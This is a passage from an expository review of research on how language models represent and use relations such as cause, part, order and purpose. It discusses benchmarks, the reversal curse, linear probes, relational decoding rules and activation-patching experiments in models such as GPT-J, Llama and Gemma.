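In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Each problem involves imaginary crystals whose properties, such as temperature and radiation, affect one another and the crystal's resonance frequency. A program generates new causal relations for each problem. The model gets past measurements, then experiments on one crystal by changing some of its properties. It must then predict the frequency of another crystal and identify the causal relations.

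On problems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time when it had only past measurements, but its F1 score for the causal arrows was 0.47 out of 1. When it could also run experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 score for the arrows rose to 0.80.

Yang and colleagues correctly conclude that a model can predict well without understanding the causes, but their task makes this easier than it sounds. The model receives all the other properties of the second crystal, so it needs to capture only how the frequency depends on them. Whether radiation affects temperature makes no difference to the prediction. As with Richens and colleagues' agents, good performance on a task shows only the causal knowledge that the task requires.

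The models also stopped too soon, typically leaving about half of their experiments unused. Models that failed often gave an explanation that conflicted with their own data. Prompting a model to check its explanation against the data raised its accuracy from 48% to 60% on problems with four variables.

Lucky guesses can also inflate scores for identifying causal arrows. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, random guessing produced an F1 score of 23.6% because the graphs had so many arrows that some guesses were bound to be right. Reducing the number of arrows lowered the random-guessing score to 16.9%.

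### Parts

In 1987, Morton Winston, Roger Chaffin and Douglas Herrmann argued that "part of" covers several relations. A man's arm is part of him, and he may be part of a philosophy department, but his arm isn't part of the department. This is because the arm is a component of his body and he is a member of the department. Winston and his colleagues distinguished six kinds of part, including a slice of a pie, the steel in a car, and paying as part of shopping. If one thing is part of a second and the second is part of a third, the first is usually part of the third when both steps use the same kind. For example, a spoke is part of a wheel and a wheel is part of a bicycle, so a spoke is part of a bicycle.

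If we ask a model whether a spoke is part of a bicycle, it could answer yes because the two words often occur together. Asking whether a bicycle is part of a spoke would catch this, since the words are the same but the correct answer is no. A model could also have learned to answer yes to every chain of parts, so we need chains where the correct answer is no, like the one about the arm. We could use invented words to rule out familiar associations. For example, if every wug has a dax as a component, and one wug is a member of a chess club, is its dax part of the club?

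There is less evidence on how models handle parts than on how they handle causes, and it is older. In 2016, Anna Gladkova and colleagues tested word vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers, on analogies for three kinds of part. A typical problem was to complete "player is to team as ship is to...". The vectors did poorly on these analogies but well on grammatical relations such as singular and plural.

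Yuling Gu, Bhavana Dalvi Mishra and Peter Clark tested language models in 2023 with 11,720 true-or-false questions about the parts of 100 everyday things. One false statement was that the yolk of an egg surrounds the shell. GPT-3 and a model called Macaw got 54–59% right, while guessing would give about 50%. Some of their answers were also contradictory, such as "true" both for one part surrounding another and for the reverse.

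The researchers then added a program that made each model's answers consistent, which improved accuracy by 16–20%. The models evidently had some of the right information but didn't combine it. The program also had to supply the rule that two things can't surround each other, which anyone who grasps the relation should know. Current models would probably do much better. But neither study used chains that switch from one kind of part to another, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can distinguish the kinds of part.

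### Order

As with the two lamps, a model could answer which event happened first by relying on which one the sentence mentions first. It would then be right about "Ana locked the door before she fed the cat" but wrong about "Before Ana fed the cat, she locked the door". Eve Clark found in 1971 that many three- and four-year-olds made the same mistake, acting out such sentences in the order they heard the events.

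A model may also know how events usually go, so it can work out that someone ate breakfast after waking up without understanding "after". In 2024, Bahare Fatemi and colleagues introduced *Test of Time*, which removes this help by using made-up dates and codes for people and their relations. Models did best when the facts about the same person appeared together in chronological order, and worse when the researchers shuffled them. Shuffling the facts doesn't change when anything happened, so the models were partly relying on how the facts were arranged in the text.

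Chains of comparisons raise a similar problem. Suppose Ann is older than Beth, and Beth is older than Cara. A model could identify Ann as the oldest because hers is the only name that never comes after "older than". In a 1971 study of four-year-olds, Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso avoided this problem by using five sticks, A to E, in order of length. The children learned only how neighbouring sticks compared, and then had to compare B with D. B and D had each been the longer stick in one pair and the shorter in another, so the children couldn't succeed by remembering which stick was usually longer. Most of them got it right, as long as they remembered the pairs.

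Language models can often follow a chain of reasoning, but their accuracy depends too much on the order in which the steps are presented. In 2024, Xinyun Chen and colleagues gave several models logic problems with the premises either in the order needed for the proof or rearranged. Rearranging them lowered accuracy by more than 30% in some cases. This suggests that the models' use of the relations among the premises was unreliable. It doesn't show that they failed to grasp those relations, since people also find jumbled premises harder.

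### Facts that work in only one direction

The best-known failure involving order concerns word order in training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", then asked it who directed the film. The model almost never answered correctly, though a person who had learned the fact could do so easily.

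When a fact began with the description, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time if the question also began with the description, but gave the right description 0.1% of the time if the question began with the name. When it failed to name Daphne Barrington, it assigned her name no higher probability than a random name. Using larger models, rewording each fact, and including other facts in both orders didn't help.

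GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what GPT-4 had read, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals.

The models could still use the relation in both directions when the prompt supplied the fact. If it said that Daphne Barrington directed the film, they could name the film's director. The problem was retrieving facts learned in training. People have a milder version of it, since most of us can say the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. Failing to recall a fact in one direction is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't grasp the relation, though it does show that the model hasn't stored the fact in a form that can be retrieved in either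 direction.

Next-word prediction offers a natural explanation. A sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington trains the model to produce the film after her name, but not her name after the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation by comparing two models. Llama, which predicts the next word, got none of the reversed questions right. GLM, which learns to fill in gaps using the words on both sides, got about 80% right. A new training method that also used words on both sides raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

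In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept next-word prediction but trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names and certain other phrases intact. This made the models far better at reversed questions. Golovneva and colleagues argue that adding more text wouldn't solve the problem, because most facts are so rare that the training text may state them in only one order.

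In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues studied a version of the problem that involves comparison. They trained a model on statements about invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested whether it would prefer "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the opposite. The model did badly after this training but very well when the statements were in its prompt. The researchers therefore had a model draw conclusions from the statements in its prompt and added those conclusions to the training text, which helped the trained model generalise. In some cases, ordinary training was enough because the reversed facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

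### Purposes

A carpenter buys a screwdriver, which its maker designed for turning screws. She mostly uses it to open tins of paint, and she could also use it to prop open a window. A test about purposes should specify whether it covers an object's designed function, its usual use or a possible use.

Familiar objects make it difficult to test whether a model can recognise what something could be used for, because their designed function and usual use are normally the same and people often write about both. A model can learn that hammers go with nails from text alone. Researchers therefore have to make the usual tool unavailable.

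In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik gave children, adults and language models problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with drawing, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot. The language models did so less often, although they were about as good as people at identifying which objects usually go together.

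*Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) tested people and models on new problems that call for using an object in an unusual way, such as finding something to dig a hole with when the best available object is a table tennis racket. GPT-3.5 did much worse than people, but GPT-4o matched them when it reasoned step by step. Adding more objects to choose from made the task harder for people and models, though GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did far better than chance. Showing the objects in pictures made little difference to people or GPT-4o but lowered Claude's score considerably.

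The researchers wrote these problems from scratch, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers. It could still have learned that flat, stiff things are good for digging without working out why. A stronger test would change one property at a time. If the racket were made of soft foam, a model that understood why a stiff racket works for digging should choose something else.

Models make a different kind of mistake when they answer freely. The *MacGyver* test, which Yufei Tian and colleagues introduced in 2023, has more than 1,600 practical problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. People did well in familiar situations but often lacked specialised knowledge. Models attempted a wider range of problems but proposed physically impossible solutions.

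People also have trouble seeing past an object's usual use. In Karl Duncker's 1945 candle problem, they have to fix a candle to a wall using tacks and a box. They are less likely to use the box as a shelf if they first see it full of tacks. Tim German and Margaret Anne Defeyter found in 2000 that seeing a box used as a container affected six- and seven-year-olds but not five-year-olds. So people can stick to an object's usual use and still understand what it is for, and that understanding may even be why they stick to it.

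None of these experiments separates what an object was made for from what it is usually used for. Adina Matan and Susan Carey did this with people in 2001 by describing objects that someone had made for one purpose, such as watering flowers, and someone else used for another, such as making tea. Adults and six-year-olds mostly went by the maker's purpose when deciding what the object was, while four-year-olds were less consistent. Researchers could give language models the same kind of story about an invented object. Some of the stories should mention the later use first, so that a model can't succeed by always choosing the first purpose mentioned.

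### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A model that can define "cause" or "part" may still be unable to use the definition. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) study this gap in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, naming it after the fake villages of the Potemkin story. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and said so when the researchers asked.

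Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong, so a few good questions are enough to show that a person understands. If models can misunderstand concepts in other ways, passing the same exam doesn't show that they understand.

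The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They then had to recognise, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. They were wrong about 40% of the time when producing or editing examples, and about 28% of the time when recognising them. The reported "potemkin rate" for recognising examples is 55% because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing would score 100%.

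The critique *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that this doubling makes the results look worse. It wrongly halves all three rates, since Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the one for recognising examples. More importantly, it objects that they never gave people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they say no person who understood the concept would make, but people, like Strevens's physics student, can also learn things by rote that they can't apply. The gap may still be larger in models than in people, but we can't tell how much larger without testing people.

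Another possible explanation is that giving one correct definition is too easy a test. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by also requiring a model to get several examples right before they counted it as passing. Models that met this stricter requirement did only modestly better on ten further examples.

Another test measured whether models were consistently wrong or contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. Reasoning apparently made models more consistent, though not necessarily right.

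In a final test, the models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. One model wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked its answer as wrong. About 31% of all the grades were wrong by the test's standard. The test counts every wrong grade as a failure to understand the concept, but some may have been slips in counting generations.

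Reasoning doesn't always help models apply definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models deliberately false definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. The paper suggests that the reasoning models had enough information about the subject to fill in what the definitions left out, and so did not detect the omission. Sometimes a model identified the problem in its reasoning but still accepted the definition.

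## Reading relations from a model's internal states

A right answer about capitals or opposites doesn't show how a model reached it, so researchers also look for relations in the model's activations. They might test whether they can get from one member of a pair to the other, for example by checking whether a simple rule for capitals turns the activation for "France" into the one that produces "Paris". Or they might test whether a probe can identify the relation itself, such as how "dog" and "animal" are related, from the activations for a sentence containing both words.

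### A matrix and an offset

The simplest useful rule for getting from a country to its capital multiplies the country's vector by a matrix and adds an offset:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the vector for the subject (the country), o is the vector for the object (the capital), W is the matrix and b is the offset. W and b are the same for every country.

Suppose a model used only two numbers for each place, the rows of W were (1, 1) and (0, 2), and b was (3, −1). To get the capital's first number, we add the country's two numbers and then add 3. To get its second, we double the country's second number and subtract 1.

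| Country | Its vector | Result of the rule | Vector for the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (2, 1) | (6, 1) | Paris (6, 1) |
| Japan | (1, 3) | (7, 5) | Tokyo (7, 5) |
| Peru | (0, 2) | (5, 3) | Lima (5, 3) |
| Kenya | (3, 2) | (8, 3) | Nairobi (8.1, 2.8) |

France, Japan and Peru are enough to fix all six numbers in the rule, so their perfect fit is not evidence that capitals follow a rule of this kind. The close prediction for Kenya is evidence, because Kenya was not used to fix the numbers. The rule needs a matrix as well as an offset because the offset from France to Paris is (4, 0), while the offset from Japan to Tokyo is (6, 2).

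The idea goes back to *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000), which used vectors for concepts and matrices for relations, without an offset. Paccanaro and Hinton trained both together on family relationships, so that multiplying a person's vector by a relation's matrix gave roughly the relative's vector. Their system could then infer relationships it had not been given.

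In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for similar rules in language models, which had not been trained to follow them. They studied 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For each relation, they took eight examples and measured how small changes to the subject's activation would change the final activation, from which the model predicts the next token. These measurements gave them a rule consisting of a matrix and an offset. They tested the rule on new subjects by checking how often it produced the same first token as the model.

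For 48% of the relations, the rule matched the model's answers for most subjects. For some of the others, it hardly matched at all. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, for example, but no rule of this kind matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The model evidently retrieves those names in a more complicated way.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The rule matched the model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but 7.5% of the time for a person's father. To find out why, they estimated what the model was likely to output about each subject after the words "is known for", without using any particular relation. The rule for a relation tended to fit better when the model's answers were more prominent in this estimate, with a correlation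 of 0.74 across 28 relations.

So a good fit seems to depend largely on whether the answer is already prominent in the subject's activation. France is strongly associated with Paris, but few people are known for their fathers. An exception is the rule for the gender of a first name, which fitted well although names aren't known for their gender, probably because there were only two possible answers.

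### Reading answers about a sentence

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) treated a sentence as the subject, a question about it as the relation and the answer as the object. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B on four questions: what language a sentence is in, what its tense is, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true.

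They first recorded the probability the model gave each possible answer. They then fitted a linear probe to reproduce those probabilities from the activation for the sentence without the question. As a baseline, they fitted another probe after shuffling the activations among the sentences. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 1 for Llama's middle layer.

| Question | Model against the correct answers | Probe against the model's answers | Baseline against the model's answers |
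|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Tense | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Fact or opinion | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| True or false | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The probe also came close to the probabilities themselves. Valer and colleagues measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The probe's divergence ranged from 0.02 for tense to 0.10 for fact or opinion, while the baseline's ranged from 0.49 to 2.04.

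Llama was slightly worse at separating facts from opinions than a program that always gives the most common answer, yet the probe could predict Llama's answers fairly well. A probe may therefore be reading the model's mistaken judgment.

In Gemma, tense and truth were also easy to read, but language was much harder, scoring 0.62. The probe did no better than the baseline on fact or opinion. Gemma gave almost the same probabilities for every sentence on that question, so there was little variation for the probe to detect.

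Language and tense were already readable in the early layers, while truth and subjectivity were most readable in the middle ones. Rewording the question about truth made almost no difference in Llama. When Valer and colleagues adapted the 2023 method to these questions, it performed nearly as well as the new probe only on truth. Some of the relations that did not fit the 2023 method might therefore be readable by another linear method.

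These results can't show whether either model represents the direction of a relation, because tense and truth are closer to properties of one sentence than to relations between two things. "Past" can be the tense of a sentence, but swapping their roles makes no sense.

### Opposites and kinds

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet, a large database of English, for each of four relations: synonymy (same meaning), antonymy (opposite meaning), hypernymy (a more general term) and hyponymy (a more specific term). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs and put every pair into neutral sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal".

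The researchers averaged the activations across each sentence and trained a linear probe to pick one of the five categories. No word appeared in both the training and test pairs. The table gives the percentage the probe got right, averaged over each model's layers. Guessing would give 20%.

| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 65 | 68 | 91 |
| Hyponymy | 55 | 59 | 80 |
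| Hypernymy | 50 | 52 | 66 |
| Synonymy | 46 | 50 | 72 |
| Unrelated | 49 | 62 | 86 |

Antonymy was the easiest relation to read in every model. Diera and Scherp call synonymy the hardest. That is true of the two smaller models, but in Llama, hypernymy was harder on average.

To test for direction, the researchers swapped the two related words in each sentence. Swapping "dog" and "animal", for example, switches the correct answer between hypernymy and hyponymy. A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer both times, so it could do well in one order only by doing badly in the other.

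| Percentage correct at the best layer | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy pairs, original order | 69 | 71 | 88 |
| Hypernymy pairs, reversed | 60 | 63 | 81 |
| Hyponymy pairs, original order | 67 | 74 | 89 |
| Hyponymy pairs, reversed | 43 | 45 | 65 |

In Llama, the probe did fairly well in both orders, so it recovered the direction of the relation to some extent. It was much less reliable in the smaller models, especially on reversed hyponymy pairs. Diera and Scherp conclude that models favour hypernymy. But their paper is inconsistent about whether "dog relates to animal" or "animal relates to dog" counts as hypernymy, so it is safer to say only that one order was easier than the other.

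The probe might also get the direction right without reading a relation between the two words. "Animal" is a more general word than "dog", and the probe could go by how general the word in each position is. It might recognise "happy" and "sad" as antonyms because each has an opposite. Researchers could check this by pairing the same kinds of words differently. "Happy" and "poor" each have an opposite but are not opposites of each other, and "vehicle" is more general than "beagle" although a beagle isn't a vehicle. If the probe called these pairs unrelated, it would have to be using some information about how the two words fit together.

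Diera and Scherp also broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing. For each relation, they chose the few hundred features, out of 32,768, that a probe relied on most.

In Llama, adding a relation's features to sentences with unrelated words made the probe 66 to 79 percentage points more likely to predict that relation. Removing the features from sentences with related words changed the probe's answer from correct to incorrect in 62% of all antonymy examples, compared with 41% for hyponymy, 35% for hypernymy and 24% for synonymy. The effects in the smaller models were weak or unstable. Adding or removing the same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

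As Diera and Scherp acknowledge, these figures measure changes in the probe's answers, not in the model's output. They chose the features to which the probe gave the most weight, so changing them was expected to affect its answers. The experiment locates the information the probe uses but doesn't show whether the model uses it too.

### Information the model may not use

Hernandez and colleagues found that GPT-J could give a false answer while its activations contained the true one. They gave it prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence again. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When they instead applied the rule for each relation to the subject's activation, such as the rule for capitals to the activation for "England", the true answer ranked first 54% of the time. Someone who relied only on this reading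 would often wrongly predict what the model was about to write.

GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To check whether the model ever used this kind of information, they ran the rule backwards, using the matrix to calculate how to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the rule would give "guitar". They then checked whether GPT-J's answer changed too. For several relations, this worked about as well as replacing his activation with that of someone who does play the guitar. This is good evidence that the model uses the information about instruments in the activation, but not that it has a separate state for playing an instrument.

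### Probes that do the work themselves

A flexible enough probe can learn a task that the model never learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) suggested a way to detect this. Suppose a probe has to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. In the control task, every word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. "Dog" might always be a verb and "ran" always a preposition. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them.

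Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an earlier language model. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A more flexible probe, with one extra layer, got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the more flexible one did nearly as well on labels that meant nothing. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

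One control for a probe of a relation between two things is to shuffle the answers among the pairs. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this with a probe for whether two countries share a border. A control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether activations from different points in a chain of reasoning could lead a model to the right answer. Activations from earlier points did so more often, so a probe might have relied on position alone. The researchers therefore also trained one probe on random labels that depended only on position, and another on real labels shuffled among activations at the same position.

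Control scores depend on the activations as well as the probe, however. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that had seemed highly selective in other tests got 74% of the random labels right. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task can only come from the probe. If an activation makes it easy to tell which word is present, random labels for words are easier to memorise. Hewitt and Liang found signs of this themselves, since the same linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, although slightly less accurate on the real labels.

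The linear probes in the two 2026 studies are less open to this worry because the researchers tested them on new sentences or new words. A linear probe also can't work out whether two readings match from the readings alone, as we saw with the two coins. But it can add up how general each word is, so it might detect hypernymy partly on its own.

### An association or a relation?

A rule that turns "France" into "Paris" might work even if nothing in the model represents the relation between a country and its capital. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the rule for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Rules for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were largely interchangeable, each matching the expected answers about 65% of the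 time. The rule for occupations did better on characteristics than the rule fitted to characteristics. Christ and colleagues conclude that such rules mostly extract general properties, such as gender or country, and are not specific to one relation.

Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and fitted one rule for capitals and another for largest cities. The rule for capitals gave the right city for 12 countries. It still gave 12 capitals when they kept its offset but replaced its matrix part with the one from the rule for largest cities. The offset alone gave none. So the matrix part seems to supply information about the country, and the offset seems to determine whether the answer is the capital or the largest city. The test was small, and the rules missed nearly half the answers, though the model itself got them all right.

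Arithmetic provides better evidence of structure among relations. Christ and colleagues trained a compact formula to produce the rule for a relation, such as adding 6, from the model's vector for that relation. For arithmetic relations not in its training, the formula produced rules that gave the right answer 96% of the time on average. For everyday relations, it succeeded only when the new relation was almost interchangeable with one used in training.

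Another test would be whether a model can use a relation in both directions. Someone who understands that Paris is the capital of France can also say which country has Paris as its capital. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) describes how researchers can invert a rule that goes from cities to countries, so that it leads from "France" back towards French cities. But the researchers do the inverting, and models often can't retrieve a fact in the opposite direction, a failure known as the reversal curse. Finding a state for "capital of" that the model itself uses in both directions, including for countries not used to find that state, would be more informative.

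Another test would chain relations together. If a city is in a country and the country is on a continent, then the city is on that continent. Researchers could apply the rule for countries and then the rule for continents, and check whether the result matches the model's answer when asked for the city's continent. This is difficult because Hernandez and colleagues' rules map an activation in an earlier layer to one in the last layer, so the output of one rule isn't the right kind of input for the next. Paccanaro and Hinton avoided this problem by using the same kind of vector for subjects and objects.

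The places should also be invented and described in the prompt, since a model could connect Paris with Europe without using the fact that Paris is in France. The model would then have to combine the two relations and keep track of which place fills which role.

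## Changing a model's internal states to test how it uses relations

Causal interventions can show whether a model uses the relations that probes find in its activations. Qin and colleagues ran such interventions on 11 freely downloadable models with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Each prompt contained two relationships among three people, places or things, followed by a question about them. For example, if Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's daughter, then Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The models had to answer in one word, without worked examples or special training.

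The prompts covered 14 settings, of which two involved kinship and eight involved orderings, such as who is older or which building is further east. Two more involved equivalence, such as whether two variables are equal, and two involved positive or negative interactions, such as one gene activating or repressing another. The larger models did about as well with random three-letter strings as with ordinary names.

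### Moving a name into another family

Qin and colleagues replaced the activations for the first "Beth" in one text, at every layer, with those for "Eve", who is Daisy's daughter in a second text about a family with the same structure. They left all other activations unchanged, including those for the second "Beth". They call this a mosaic because it combines activations from different prompts.

The models treated Alice as Eve's mother, which rules out the label "has mother Daisy" on Eve. But they could have connected Eve's name with any of several other things, which two further questions help to distinguish.

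| What the model stores | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter | Alice's granddaughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label on each daughter naming her mother | Daisy | Unknown | Unknown |
| Each name with its place in the text | Alice | Unknown | Unknown |
| Two separate mother–daughter pairs | Alice | Unknown | Unknown |
| One family with a role for each person | Alice | Carol | Carol |

The models answered as the last row predicts. This is surprising because neither text connects Eve with Carol. If the models had stored only places in the text or separate pairs, the mosaic would amount to "Alice has daughter Eve; Beth has daughter Carol". The models must also have tracked that the daughter in the first sentence is the mother in the second. Eve's name apparently took over the role of the person who is both.

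When the researchers asked who Alice's daughter was, Google's Gemma-3-27B split its probability between Beth and Eve. We would expect this if both names now filled the same role, since the second "Beth" was still in place.

Qin and colleagues ran each experiment with 50 sets of names. The pattern held in every setting and model they tried, as long as the model could answer the original questions. When it couldn't, the results are hard to interpret, because the model's answers are the only measure of what the mosaic contains.

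They also tested more directly whether the models relied on positions in the text. In one test, they swapped the position signals that the network's design supplies for Alice and Beth. In another, they added blank spaces to the prompts so that they could record each name at the position where the other normally stood. A model that inferred the relationship from these positions should have concluded that Alice was Beth's daughter, but the answers hardly changed in either test.

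### Adding a name to a role

A model that keeps names separate from roles needs some way to connect them. Qin and colleagues propose that it adds them:

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_sym(s)

Here a(n, s) is the activation for a person with name n in role s. It is roughly the sum of one list of numbers for the name and another for the role, which is called a "symbol" in the paper.

If this is right, moving someone from one role to another should change her activation by the same amount whatever her name is. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that the grandmother's role was (1, 0) and the granddaughter's was (0, 3). If Daisy's name was (2, 7), her activation would be (3, 7) as the grandmother and (2, 10) as the granddaughter. The difference is (−1, 3), and Daisy's name has cancelled out. We could therefore use it to make Alice and Carol change places:

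| | Name | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (5, 1) | (6, 1), grandmother | Add (−1, 3) | (5, 4), granddaughter |
| Carol | (8, 2) | (8, 5), granddaughter | Subtract (−1, 3) | (9, 2), grandmother |

The researchers measured the real difference with two prompts, one that put Daisy at the start of a family and one that put her at the end. They added this difference to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's. The models then generally answered as if Carol were the grandmother and Alice the granddaughter.

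Smolensky multiplied names by roles because the sum of "Alice" and "Bob" is the same whoever loves whom. A transformer can add each name to its role instead, because it keeps a separate activation for each token and never has to add the names together.

The swap gave unexpected results in some spatial settings, such as east and west. Qin and colleagues suspect that words later in the text carry copies of the same information, which the swap left unchanged. The swap also can't test equivalence, because exchanging two equal variables makes no difference.

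### Combining links when a question requires it

A model could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter while it reads, or it could store two links and combine them when someone asks. To find out which, Qin and colleagues used a second text, in which Alice has *mother* Beth and Beth has daughter Carol, so Carol is Alice's sister. They took the activations for "has daughter Carol" from the second text and put them into the first.

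If the model had worked out Carol's place in the family, it should treat her as Alice's sister. If it had stored only that Carol is Beth's daughter, it should combine this with the first text's statement that Beth is Alice's daughter, and still treat Carol as Alice's granddaughter. The models usually treated her as the granddaughter, so they seem to store relationships mainly as links between pairs of people.

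There were exceptions, mostly in the family setting. When the researchers did the reverse, moving activations from the text about a granddaughter into the text about a sister, Gemma-3-27B answered two questions according to the granddaughter text and another according to the sister text. It also had trouble with a question about Beth and Carol, whose relationship was the same in both texts. The model may therefore store some conclusions as well as the links. Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which it uses.

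### Planting a false memory

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that works in this way has to use Beth's name to find her role, her role to find her mother's role, and her mother's role to find her mother's name. Keys determine what a later word draws on and values are what it receives, so the model should need names in the keys for the first step and in the values for the last.

Qin and colleagues tested this by replacing keys and values with their averages over 100 prompts with different names, which removes information about any particular name. Gemma-3-27B could still answer when names remained only in the keys of its first half and the values of its second half, but not when they swapped the halves. They then removed names from as many of the remaining keys and values as possible, and found that the model could still answer with names in only about 200 of them, roughly 1% of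 the total.

Finally, they replaced the values that supplied Alice's name with the ones for Daisy's. The model still identified Alice's daughter as Beth, but it now identified Beth's mother as Daisy. The reversal curse doesn't normally arise when the fact is in the prompt, as it is here, but Gemma-3-27B still depends on different stored information for each direction.

Yes-or-no questions gave a different result. To answer "Is Beth's mother Alice?", the model can compare the roles of the two people without retrieving a name. When the researchers replaced the keys for Alice with those for Daisy, the model answered yes both when asked whether Beth's mother was Daisy and when asked whether Daisy's daughter was Beth.

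The keys and values that remained are enough for the model to answer, but it may not need those particular ones. At some stages of the removal, the discarded keys and values could also support correct answers. On yes-or-no questions, the share that remained was about 1% for families in Gemma-3-27B, 11% for gene interactions in the same model, and 14% for families in Llama-3.1-8B.

### A grid of people and facts

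Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied longer texts that give several facts about each of several people. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin.

The researchers numbered the people and the relations in the order in which the text introduced them. Berlin, for example, belongs to the second person and the second relation. A linear method could recover both numbers from the activation for "Berlin" in the middle layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On a plot of the method's two main directions, the activations for the cities formed a rough grid, with people along one direction, relations along the other, and each fact in its own cell.

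To test whether the models used this grid, Dai and colleagues moved the activation for an answer such as "Berlin" towards 10,000 points across it. They asked for the answer by analogy: "If Sean goes with Perm, what goes with Jose?" The model favoured "Berlin" most when the activation for "Berlin" was in its original cell. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

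The researchers could also change which fact the model looked up. If the question pairs Sean with Phoenix, the answer for Jose is Austin. Shifting the activation for "Phoenix" from the first relation to the second should make the model more likely to answer "Berlin", and such shifts had the expected effect.

These numbers seem to be more than positions in the text. The grid kept its general shape when Dai and colleagues shuffled or removed some of the facts about later people, and relations with similar meanings, such as hating a job and disliking one, had similar places in it.

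It is less clear that the grid is the same for different topics. When the researchers fitted their method to texts about one topic, its success on other topics varied. It did better after they corrected for a shift between topics. But they calculated this correction separately for each cell, using examples whose cell they already knew, so some of the improvement was guaranteed.

### Roles in a repeated pattern

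An earlier study found something similar for sameness. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made from random words, followed by an unfinished third. In the pattern ABA, the last word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. The model completed 95% of the patterns correctly. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues had studied how seven-month-old babies learn rules of this kind.

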